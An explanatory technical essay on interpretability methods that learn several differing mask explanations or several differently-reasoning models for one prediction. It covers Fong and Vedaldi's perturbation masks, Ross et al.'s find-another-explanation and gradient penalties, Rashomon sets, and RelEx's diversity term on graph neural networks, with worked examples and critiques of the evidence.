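# Several explanations for one prediction: learning masks that differ, and what the variety does for users

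## What a mask explanation is, and why one prediction can have several

A mask explanation explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by marking parts of the input that are enough for the model to make that prediction, such as pixels in a photograph, words in a review, or links in a network. Often more than one set of parts is enough, but standard methods return only one. Some methods therefore learn several masks in turn, making each new mask differ from the earlier ones. Their designers hope that people who see several explanations will understand the model better, or trust it more, than people who see one.

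The model is usually a classifier, a program that takes an input and gives a score to each class on a fixed list. For a photograph, the scores might be 0.95 for "boat" and 0.02 for "bridge", and the prediction is the class with the highest score. In a large neural network, nobody can find the reason for the 0.95 by reading the millions of internal numbers that produce it, but we can change the photograph and see how the score changes.

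### Masks and fill values

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned this into a systematic search. Their mask gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. A classifier still needs a complete image, so something has to stand in for whatever the mask removes. That something is the fill value, and in the simplest case each pixel of the masked image is a weighted average:

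masked pixel = m × original pixel + (1 − m) × fill value

Fong and Vedaldi tried filling the masked area with a constant colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses black, partly because it makes the irrelevant areas look dark and partly because a black image carries little information and produces an uncertain prediction. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) filled each gap with the average value from the data because zeros changed the predictions more. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, used pixels from a random other image and found on one image collection that the choice of fill can matter. So when a method reports that a region is sufficient, the result applies to a particular fill, since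 a hull on a black background is a different input from the same hull on a blurred sea.

### The usual objective

A mask that keeps everything preserves the score and explains nothing. The search therefore has to balance a high score against a small mask, and Fong and Vedaldi wrote the balance as a quantity to minimise:

λ × (sum of the mask values) − (score of the masked image)

They called this the "preservation game". The number λ sets how heavily the method penalizes keeping a pixel. An on/off mask and a count of the pixels it keeps would be ideal, but the number of possible on/off masks doubles with every extra pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the fractional mask and the sum of its values stand in for the on/off mask and the count. Fractions make it possible to use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the mask values slightly in the direction that lowers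 the total. In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) applied much the same method to graphs, with a mask over the links between nodes.

The goal of the "deletion game" is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop sharply. The two games can select different regions of the same photograph, even though they seem like opposites.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object to the weight λ because a class score and a mask area have no common unit, so nobody can say what a given λ means or compare masks learned under different values of λ. They instead fix the area, find the best mask of that area, and repeat this for several areas until they reach the smallest one whose score passes a chosen threshold. The result is easy to interpret because no smaller mask does as well, but another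 mask of the same size elsewhere in the image might do just as well.

### A boat with a hull and a sail

Suppose a photograph has two parts that matter, a hull and a sail. The model scores "boat" at 0.95 when both are visible, at 0.90 with either one alone, and at 0.05 with neither. Let λ be 0.1 for each part kept.

| Parts kept | Score for "boat" | Size penalty | Penalty minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
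| Hull and sail | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.75 |
| Hull only | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Sail only | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The search picks the mask with the lowest value, so it keeps one part. The hull and the sail tie exactly, and which one the user sees depends on things like where the search starts. The output doesn't show that they tied. The search would keep both only if λ were below 0.05, and then the user would see one large mask without knowing that half of it would have been enough.

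The deletion game, by contrast, marks the hull and the sail together. Suppose it minimises the model's score plus a penalty of 0.1 for each part removed. The total is 0.95 with nothing removed, 1.00 with one part removed, and 0.25 with both removed. But the game would mark the same two parts for a model that scored only 0.50 on either alone, so it does not establish that each part is enough on its own.

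The cruder test, removing one part at a time, does worst. Removing the sail lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.90, and so does removing the hull instead. Each part looks nearly irrelevant, although the prediction is gone when both are removed. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the limiting case, a tiny network with two inputs, both switched on, where setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged. Methods that use the gradient (how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly) have the same problem there, because the gradient is also zero.

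Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) deliberately created this situation for a real network trained on photographs. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, they started from an image of pure noise and optimised two patches in it until either patch alone produced the same class score as the pair. They then measured how nine explanation methods divided the credit between the patches. For the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues, the correlation between the two patches' shares was −0.680, the lowest of the nine, so the more credit one patch received, the less the other tended to get. Khakzar and colleagues had expected this, because the smallest sufficient region needs to include only one of the patches. A high correlation doesn't prove that a method is good either, since the method with the highest one also gave credit to a patch that the researchers had built to have no effect.

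The tie between masks also distorts how explanations are scored. A common test deletes the marked pixels first and gives the mask a better rating if the model's score falls quickly. In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) show an image where a mask and its complement each lead the model to the right answer, so the mask rates poorly on the deletion test. They suspect that this is common in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. On that collection, their explainer beat a popular rival when they revealed the marked pixels first (0.739 against 0.637) but lost when they deleted them first (0.581 against 0.384, where lower is better). This evidence is indirect because their explainer produces only one mask per image and doesn't search for a second.

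### Finding the others

Carter and colleagues searched for several explanations of one prediction. Their "sufficient input subsets" are minimal sets of input parts that keep the score above a threshold when everything else is missing. To find the first set, the procedure removes parts one by one, always the one whose removal lowers the score least, until none remain. It then adds parts back in reverse order until the score passes the threshold again, and the parts it has added back form the set. The procedure blanks out that set and repeats the search on the remaining parts, stopping when they can no longer reach the threshold. In the boat example, with a threshold of 0.85, it would return one part, then the other, and then stop because the remaining score is only 0.05.

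The number of sets depends on the model's logic. If the score works like an "or", the maximum over several separate groups of features that each pass the threshold, the procedure returns each group as its own set. If it works like an "and", the minimum over those groups, the procedure returns one set containing them all. In a beer review that a text model had flagged as positive about aroma, Carter and colleagues found three separate sets of words, each sufficient on its own for that decision. They argue that only the whole collection accounts for the decision, because blanking out one set doesn't change it, while blanking out all of them reverses it.

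The sets must not overlap, which limits the computation the search needs and keeps the list short. But if a model needs any two of three features, the procedure reports one pair, finds only one feature left, and stops, so it misses the other two pairs. Learned masks can instead allow overlap but penalise it, for instance through the Dice coefficient.

Several reasons within one model are easy to confuse with several models that agree on a prediction for different reasons. Carter and colleagues trained two types of network on the beer reviews and two on handwritten digits, with similar performance within each pair. The evidence that sufficed for one network was typically insufficient for its partner. A mask from a second network can show a developer that equally good models use different evidence, but it does not reveal a second reason inside the first network. The hull and the sail are two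 reasons in one model, so a user who relies on that model is exposed to both.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be wrong about the model and still look sensible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation is the model's real reasoning. If it is not, this may be the worst case, worse than an explanation that looks odd. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

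Masks seem to have an advantage here because anyone can feed the masked image back to the model and check the score, though this check is weaker than it looks because the shape of the removed region can itself carry a signal. This can happen even when the search favours smooth masks, as it did in a test by Gupta and colleagues. They took a picture of a bird that their network labelled correctly with a score of at least 0.99, while "frog" got no more than 0.00001, and then learned a mask for "frog". As they revealed the picture in the order given by the mask, the score for "frog" averaged about 0.71. The problem matters more when an explainer has to produce a second and a third mask, because a search that must find something new may find an artefact of this kind.

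### What a user might gain

A user who has seen only the hull mask may well expect the model to miss a boat whose hull is out of view, but the score would stay at 0.90. A second mask could correct that expectation. It could also show if the model relies on poor evidence, such as the water around the boat.

Whether users gain anything depends on whether researchers measure reported trust, reliance or understanding. Reported trust is an attitude, and Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* that it should be measured with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how often people act on the model's output or how far they shift their own estimates towards it. Understanding is harder to define, but one workable test is to ask people to predict what the model will do. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version called forward simulation, in which people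 see the input and the explanation and have to name the model's decision. For the boat, researchers could ask whether the model will still answer "boat" with the hull covered.

These measures are not interchangeable. Scharowski and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, found that questionnaire answers did not match behaviour in several studies, and that most researchers use questionnaires. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) put little trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily, partly because asking a human expert felt embarrassing. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) recommends measuring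 both trust and reliance, which seems right, though neither shows whether a person knows what the model will do next.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which explanations affected how much people relied on an AI model without significantly changing how well they predicted its output. In the experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with the model's help. Some got no explanation, some got importance scores for the features, and some got counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed house that would have received a different price. These came either as single values or as ranges. Later the participants could hand the estimate to the AI or make it themselves, and those who had seen ranges handed it over significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation. That difference disappeared when the researchers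 hid three of the ten features. In a separate round, participants had to predict the AI's price for new houses, and no type of explanation made a significant difference.

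## Training several models that use different evidence: Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017

Searching for further masks can reveal a problem with a classifier, for example if the second mask falls on the water around the boat, but it doesn't change the classifier. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed training further models instead. Each new model is trained to predict the same labels from different evidence, and an expert then decides which model to use.

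### What "right for the right reasons" describes

Ross and colleagues call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct. They call it right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what domain experts know about the problem. Their example of a failure is a model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. These patients did have lower risk in the hospital data, because they had received better care, so measuring accuracy on those data did not reveal the problem. But doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have put patients at risk.

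The definition describes a model's rules, which apply to every input the model might receive, so no single explanation can satisfy it. Suppose a classifier answers "boat" whenever it finds either a hull or open water. A mask over the hull would be faithful, and an expert would approve of it, but the same classifier would label an empty lake as a boat. It is not right for the right reasons, whichever mask the user happens to see. (RelEx, a 2020 method, later carried the idea of a right reason over to the masks of one fixed model.)

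### The loss

To train a network away from evidence that an expert has ruled out, Ross and colleagues penalise its sensitivity to that evidence, as measured by the input gradient. The expert's judgement goes into an annotation matrix A, which has a row for each training example and a column for each feature. A 1 means that the feature should be irrelevant for that example, and a 0 leaves the model free to use it. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

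loss = Σ −log(probability of the correct class) + λ₁ × Σ (A × input gradient)² + λ₂ × Σ (weight)²

The first term, "right answers", is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The penalty is about 0.05 when the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.95, and about 3 when that probability is 0.05.

The second term, "right reasons", penalises the squared gradient at each entry where A is 1. For example, a gradient of 3 adds 9λ₁ to the loss if A is 1 at that entry, and nothing if A is 0. The gradient is taken of the log probabilities summed over all classes, which gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone. The third term is ordinary weight regularisation, which discourages large weights.

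The penalty only makes gradients smaller. Making them larger on relevant features would be harder, because a good model can have small gradients there when an input lies far from the boundary between two classes, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Unlike a mask, the penalty needs no fill value, since it removes nothing from the input. It also lets a model use a marked feature if the gain in accuracy is large enough. This limits the damage from careless annotations, but the model can still return to bad evidence.

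Developers usually set a number like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. That doesn't work if the held-out data contain the same misleading evidence as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large, which happened at 1,000 in most of their experiments.

### Find-another-explanation

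Often nobody has annotated the data, or nobody knows which evidence is bad. For this case the same paper describes a procedure called find-another-explanation, which fills in A automatically:

1. Train a model with A set to zero everywhere, so that the second term has no effect.
2. Compute the model's input gradients on the training examples and mark every component that is at least c times as large as the largest one.
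3. Put a 1 in A at each marked position and train another model with the new A.
4. Mark the new model's large gradients as well, add them to the marks already in A, and train again.
5. Stop when accuracy falls, or when the explanations no longer change unless λ₁ rises a great deal.

The researchers often set c to 0.67. If an input had three features with gradients of 9, 7 and 2, the procedure would mark the first two, because 7 is 78% of 9 and 2 is 22%. On their data this cutoff tended to mark between 2% and 5% of the components.

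The accumulating marks resemble the blanked-out sets of Carter and colleagues, but find-another-explanation trains a new model in every round. It produces a list of models, each with its own predictions on new inputs.

### The 2017 experiments

The simplest test used images of five by five pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A model could classify perfectly with either rule, and models trained in the ordinary way learned the corner rule every time. In the second round, the model learned the top-row rule. The third round failed, as it should with only two rules in the data, giving noisy explanations and accuracy no better than guessing. The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had raised λ₁ from 1,000 to 1,000,000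 for that round, and a penalty that large can ruin a model by itself. They relied more on the explanations having stopped changing.

For Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When they marked the squares in A, test accuracy returned to the ordinary level. Find-another-explanation also restored it after one round, without the squares being marked.

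In the following rounds the gradients often followed the strokes of the digits, but by the last round some models had started to use the squares again. The paper doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that by then A also covered much of the digit, so using the squares no longer brought a larger penalty than using the alternatives. An expert therefore cannot assume that later models are better than earlier ones.

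In the third dataset, Iris-Cancer, each of the 100 examples combined four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements of a breast tumour, and both sets of features predicted the same label. Average test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower features from the test set. Models trained with a penalty on those four features did almost equally well with and without them. The automatic procedure had a similar effect. Its first model relied heavily on the flower features, and later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy.

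The results were more mixed on real text. The models had to distinguish posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christian one. The most important words changed from round to round but stayed mostly intuitive. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable, so Ross and colleagues' claim that all the models produced this way would be accurate holds better for the training data than for new posts.

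### Why an expert may choose

After these rounds, an expert has to choose a model using more than accuracy on the training data, since several models do well on it. Her choice is legitimate because it decides which model is deployed. On Decoy MNIST, an expert who knows that a grey square has nothing to do with a digit can reject the first model and take the second, which classifies far more new digits correctly. If she were choosing between two masks of one model, every prediction would stay the same, and her choice could hide the bad evidence from users.

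Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed this role for experts but did not test it with any. They could tell which digit and flower models were better because they had planted the misleading evidence themselves. They also suggested that experts start with the inputs on which the models disagree, which is a sensible use of limited time because the choice of model matters for those inputs.

The choice works only if the selected model also ignores the rejected evidence on new inputs. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, showed that the gradient penalty doesn't guarantee this. The penalty makes the output flat with respect to a marked feature at each training example, but the output can still change with that feature between examples. Strong smoothing of the whole model prevents this but may reduce accuracy.

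Their version of Decoy MNIST was harder than the original because the decoy filled half of the image and switched sides at random. Ordinary training reached 15.1% accuracy, and the gradient penalty alone reached 72.5%. Accuracy rose to 96.9% when the penalty was combined with robust training, which changes the marked features in damaging ways and requires the model to classify the changed examples correctly.

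Heo and colleagues also tested the penalty on photographs of skin lesions, where about half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancers did. Ordinary networks had learned to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. A dermatologist who looked only at the explanations would probably prefer the penalised model, even though it misses more cancers. An expert choosing a model therefore needs to see its error rates for each group of patients as well as its explanations.

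### Training the models together

A second condition for a useful choice is that the list of models contains the good one, and find-another-explanation can miss it. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives an example with two features. Both are positive in one class and negative in the other, so the sign of either feature is enough to tell the classes apart. An ordinary network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both gradients are large everywhere, so A fills with 1s after the first round, and every later model receives the same penalty on all its features. The search therefore finds only the model that uses both features and misses the two simpler models that use one each.

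Ross's solution was to train the models at the same time and penalise each pair for having similar gradients. The measure of similarity is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients g and h:

similarity = (g · h)² / (|g|² × |h|²)

It is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the example, the diagonal model has the gradient (1, 1) and a model that uses only the first feature has (1, 0), so their similarity is 0.5. Two models that each use a different feature have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also perpendicular, but a model with the gradient (1, −1) would subtract one feature from the other and do no better than chance, so the accuracy term rules it out and leaves the two single-feature models.

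When two models' gradients are perpendicular, a small change to the input in a random direction produces uncorrelated changes in their outputs. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2018) uses this property to define a maximal set, the largest possible set of models that are accurate on the training data and independent of each other in this sense.

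Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez tested the method on data with eight features and four rules, each using its own pair of features. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, scored 99% on the training data. It scored only 49% to 75% on test sets where a single rule determined the label, because it had blended the rules. Each of the jointly trained networks closely matched a different rule.

The researchers knew in advance that there were four rules, but nobody would know the number of rules in real data. Images were harder because two networks could satisfy the penalty without their reasoning differing in any useful way. They could split the pixels between them in a checkerboard pattern, or put huge gradients on pixels that never change. Ross and colleagues therefore compressed each image to a few variables before training the classifiers. They also wrote that user studies would have to test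 whether people find such sets of models easier to interpret.

In a later paper, *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) used models of this kind to predict deaths in hospital from laboratory values, vital signs and basic patient data, and discussed the models' gradients with two intensive care clinicians. Ordinary networks associated high creatinine with somewhat lower mortality, which confused the clinicians because high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure. Blood urea nitrogen is another such sign, and the two tend to rise together, so a network that already uses one can give the other almost any weight. In a jointly trained set, one model used creatinine in the expected direction, and the other main features were divided among the models. The discussion thus revealed an overlap in the data that a single network had obscured. However, it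 was an informal conversation with only two people, and the researchers did not measure trust or understanding.

The benefit for prediction depended on the amount of training data. With 1,000 hospital visits, a group of networks trained jointly scored 0.711 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.684 for networks that differed only in their random starting points. With the full dataset of more than a million visits, both groups scored 0.750. With more data, there are probably fewer accurate models that disagree with each other.

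### Sets of equally good models

Later researchers placed this work under the broader idea of the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the existence of many equally good models for the same data. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the effect occurs in many real datasets. The Rashomon set consists of all models whose error stays below a chosen limit. For a large neural network, this set is far too big to list, and most of its members differ only in tiny changes to their weights, so the task is to find members that differ in their reasoning.

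A concept bottleneck model makes its reasoning visible by first predicting concepts that people can name, such as "stripes", and then predicting the class from those concepts alone. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested a search method on a synthetic dataset where more than seven meaningfully different combinations of concepts could explain the data. The method found six of them, while a naive method found one.

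Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Many Ways to be Right*, trained ten concept bottleneck models together on photographs. The ten share one large frozen network, and each adds its own small trainable parts. The loss is:

largest prediction error + λ × (largest concept error − α × average diversity)

The diversity of a model is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its predicted concepts and those of the other nine. The loss uses the largest error in the group, so training cannot increase diversity by letting one model become useless. The concept error similarly penalizes a model that differs from the others by misidentifying stripes.

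On a collection of animal photographs, the ten jointly trained models averaged 96.2% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for ten networks that started from different random weights. Feng and colleagues also measured how similar the models were in the weight they gave to each concept, where 1 means identical. The randomly started networks scored 0.93, so changing only the starting weights mostly produced the same reasoning. The jointly trained models scored 0.20. Ten fully separate networks trained with a diversity term scored 0.16, so the variety seems to come from that term and not from the shared network.

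All the models classified one photograph of a tiger correctly, but they used different concepts. One relied on "orange" and "stalker", another on "stripes" and "hunter", and a third mainly on "meat". Feng and colleagues suspect that "meat" reflects the dataset, where it helps to separate tigers from sheep and beavers. A zoologist would accept stripes as a reason to call an animal a tiger and might well reject meat. Although the models are about equally accurate, their reasons may not be equally good, so someone still has to inspect them.

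In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025), people other than the researchers made the selection. A prototypical-part network classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with stored image patches, called prototypes, and adding up the weighted similarities. Donnelly and colleagues keep the prototypes fixed and vary only the weights. Near the best setting, the set of weights that keep the training error below the limit is approximately an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions. Rejecting a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which cuts the ellipsoid with a plane. Every point on the cut is a model that doesn't use the prototype and still performs well. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, the set contains no such model.

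The researchers trained a bird classifier on photographs to which they had added coloured squares, and asked 31 people from an online platform to remove every prototype that focused on a square. The participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes in about 34 minutes, and the models' accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points. The participants had no training in machine learning, but they had been told what to look for. The study therefore shows that lay people can make such a selection, but not whether they would recognise a bad reason unprompted.

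Donnelly and colleagues also edited a skin lesion classifier themselves. Of its 21 prototypes, ten either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine of these, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Their program reported that every model in the set relied on the tenth. When they removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9%. The set includes only models with the same prototypes, so a newly trained network might be accurate without using that patch of skin. Until someone trains such a network, a doctor who objects to the prototype has no acceptable model to choose.

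## Successive masks over a graph: RelEx, 2020

Retraining gives an expert other models to choose from, but often the model is already in use and someone wants to know why it made a particular prediction. *RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) applies the phrase "right reason", from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, to this situation. Its explainer leaves the model unchanged and learns several masks for the same prediction, pushing each new mask away from the earlier ones. The inputs are graphs, and the masks cover edges instead of pixels.

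### Graphs and node classification

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds or people joined by friendships. In node classification, a model predicts a node's label from the node's features and surroundings. Ying and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which sport people will take up. It predicts basketball for someone with many friends who enjoy ball games, and sailing for someone whose friends, and friends of friends, like water and beach sports.

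The usual model for such a task is a graph neural network. In each layer, every node combines messages from its neighbours and updates its own list of numbers. After three layers, a node's numbers depend only on nodes up to three steps away. An explainer only has to search this neighbourhood, which is called the computation graph.

GNNExplainer, Ying and colleagues' method, searches by gradient descent, so it needs the model's gradients. Zhang and colleagues also wanted to explain models that don't provide gradients. Their main example is a type of model built from weighted rules written by a person, such as that people tend to vote for the same candidate as their spouse. RelEx needs only a model's outputs, so it works for these rule-based models as well as for neural networks.

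### How RelEx learns a mask

RelEx first collects examples of how the model behaves around the node being explained. It runs a breadth-first search from that node, visiting all its neighbours before their neighbours, and keeps each edge with a fixed probability. Every sample is a connected piece of the computation graph that contains the node. Nearby edges appear in more samples than distant ones. With a probability of 0.5, for example, a node at the end of a single chain of three edges appears in one sample out of eight. RelEx gives each piece to the black box and records the prediction.

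RelEx then trains a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph neural network, on these records to imitate the black box around this one node. People can't read this network directly, unlike the simpler stand-ins used by older explainers such as LIME, but it only has to match the black box near the node and supply gradients with respect to the edges.

With those gradients, RelEx learns a mask M over the edges by minimising

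error of the stand-in on the masked graph + sparsity penalty on M

where the error is measured against the black box's original prediction. Zhang and colleagues consider two sparsity penalties. The simpler one adds up the mask values. The other takes the edges of each node, computes the square root of the sum of their squared mask values, and adds up the results over all nodes. If each edge counts at both of its ends, four fully kept edges that meet at one node cost 6, while four edges with no node in common cost 8. This favours explanations that involve few nodes.

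The mask comes in two versions. The sigmoid version gives each edge a value between 0 and 1, so the user has to pick a threshold to decide which edges belong to the explanation. Zhang and colleagues admit that choosing one is difficult because it requires the correct explanation as a reference, which a user would not normally have. The Gumbel-softmax version approximates an on/off choice for each edge with a function that has usable gradients, so it returns a set of edges without a threshold.

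Removing an edge needs no fill value, because a graph without that edge is still a graph. Keeping an edge partially, as soft masks do, is more of a problem. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that explainers with soft masks feed weighted edges to networks trained only on unweighted ones, which makes the explanations less reliable. The same objection applies to RelEx's sigmoid masks, since the stand-in is trained on samples in which every edge is either present or absent. It should apply less to the Gumbel version.

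*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, argues that RelEx stacks several approximations, which makes its explanations less convincing, and that the stand-in is unnecessary because a mask can be learned on the original network. The first objection is the stronger one, because a mask can be sufficient for the stand-in but not for the black box. Running the masked graph through the black box would at least reveal this, but it takes one more query per mask. The second objection is correct when the original is a neural network with accessible gradients, but it doesn't apply to the rule-based models. According to *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), a later method called DnX uses a simpler, linear stand-in and can find its explanations by solving a simple convex problem.

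### The diversity term on four edges

To learn several masks, RelEx runs the search again with an extra term. The objective for mask number t is

error + sparsity penalty − α × [H(Mₜ, M₁) + … + H(Mₜ, Mₜ₋₁)]

where H is the cross-entropy between the new mask and an earlier one, and α sets the weight of the diversity term. Cross-entropy normally measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Because RelEx subtracts it and minimises the total, a new mask gets a better score if it is badly predicted by the earlier masks.

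The paper does not spell out how to compute H for two masks. A natural reading treats each mask value as the probability of keeping that edge and adds up the results:

H(new, old) = −Σ [new × ln(old) + (1 − new) × ln(1 − old)]

Suppose there are four edges and the earlier mask is (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), so it keeps the first two. An edge contributes 0.33 to H if the new mask gives it the same value, and 2.08 if the new mask gives it the opposite value. The last column of the table gives a different measure, the Jaccard overlap. It is calculated by rounding the mask values to 0 or 1, then dividing the number of edges that both masks keep by the number that at least one keeps.

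| New mask | What it keeps | Cross-entropy | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | The same two edges | 1.30 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | Almost nothing | 4.82 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | All four edges | 4.82 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) | The other two edges | 8.33 | 0 |

The exact opposite of the earlier mask scores highest, as it should. But a mask that keeps every edge, and so contains the whole earlier explanation, scores as well as one that keeps almost nothing. Adding an edge that the earlier mask left out raises the score as much as dropping one that it kept.

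A penalty on the Jaccard overlap behaves differently. *DIVE* (2024) uses one to keep apart the masks of several graph models that it trains together. The overlap always lies between 0 and 1, and once two masks share nothing, adding more edges brings no further gain. (While they do still share edges, adding others lowers the overlap too, as the third row shows.)

The reward for added edges conflicts with the sparsity penalty. Suppose the penalty is β times the sum of the mask values. For an edge that the earlier mask set to 0.1, raising the new mask's value by 1 increases the cross-entropy by ln 9, or about 2.20. So if α is greater than about 0.46β, adding the edge improves the total even if the edge has no effect on the prediction. The threshold falls as the list of masks grows. By the fifth mask, adding an edge that all four earlier masks set to 0.1 improves the total once α exceeds about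 0.11β. The problem is worst for edges that the mask has cut off from the node, because they can't send it any messages, so adding them doesn't harm the prediction.

The cross-entropy also has no upper limit. An edge on which the two masks disagree contributes 2.08 when their values are 0.9 and 0.1, 4.56 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, and 6.90 when they are 0.999 and 0.001. At exactly 1 and 0 the contribution is infinite, so a program has to cap it. The Gumbel masks are meant to be close to 0 and 1, so the same α can affect them much more strongly than it affects sigmoid masks.

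The order of the two masks in the formula matters. If the new mask's values go inside the logarithms, the search can increase H without changing which edges it keeps. For example, if the new mask copied an earlier mask with values of 0.9 and 0.1, changing the copy's values to 0.999 and 0.001 would raise H from 1.30 to 2.77, but a user would see the same explanation twice.

### Benchmark scores

Most of the paper's experiments compare RelEx with other explainers and don't involve diversity. For the TREE-GRID test, Zhang and colleagues attached grids to a binary tree, added some random edges as noise, and trained a network to tell tree nodes from grid nodes. They scored explanations by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the structure they had planted gets a higher value than a randomly chosen edge from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

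The Gumbel version of RelEx scored 0.587, GNNExplainer 0.567 and the sigmoid version of RelEx 0.547. RelEx did better on TREE-GRID-BA, which has a third kind of structure and uses a rule-based model as the black box. The sigmoid version scored 0.708 and the Gumbel version 0.628, compared with 0.522 for an adapted version of Anchors, an older explainer. GNNExplainer has no score here because it needs gradients, which the rule-based model lacks. A later poster by Zhang and colleagues gives spreads of 0.172 and 0.102 for the two RelEx scores, so quality varied widely within each version.

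The TREE-GRID result is a narrow win over GNNExplainer, a weak competitor. *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) tested GNNExplainer on four other synthetic datasets, where its scores were mostly closer to those of random explanations than to those of the two other methods tested. The ranking on TREE-GRID also may not hold on other data. Saliency maps, which use the model's gradients, came last there with 0.435, but *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes them as a consistently strong baseline that often beats more sophisticated methods.

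### The evidence for diversity: two molecules

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the diversity term with two molecules from MUTAG, a collection of 188 nitro compounds labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. But RelEx explains the labels of nodes, so the examples concern single atoms, and the black box apparently predicts each atom's type.

In one molecule, the atom belongs to two rings, a pentagon and a hexagon. The first mask keeps the pentagon, and the second keeps both rings. Zhang and colleagues regard both masks as correct but prefer the second, because it contains both core structures that the atom belongs to. This is an odd demonstration of diversity, since the second mask includes all of the first. If the rings share one bond, the pentagon has five bonds and the two rings together have ten, so the Dice coefficient between the masks is 0.67.

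The objective should also have favoured the hexagon alone. It is a smaller mask than the two rings together, which the sparsity penalty rewards, and it differs from the pentagon on more edges, which the diversity term rewards. Either the search stopped before it found the best mask, or the hexagon without the pentagon did not give the right prediction. In the second case, the atom has no separate explanation based on the hexagon, and the user sees one explanation and a larger version of it. Testing the hexagon alone on the black box would have settled the question, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

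In the other molecule, both masks contain the same hexagon. The second mask leaves out some stray edges that the first includes, but it offers no new reason for the prediction.

Such differences can arise without a diversity term. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied graph networks that produce a mask as part of each prediction. They fed the masked graph back into the same network and compared the new mask with the original. On a synthetic dataset with known important edges, those edges mostly kept their mask values, and most changes were in a subset of the unimportant edges.

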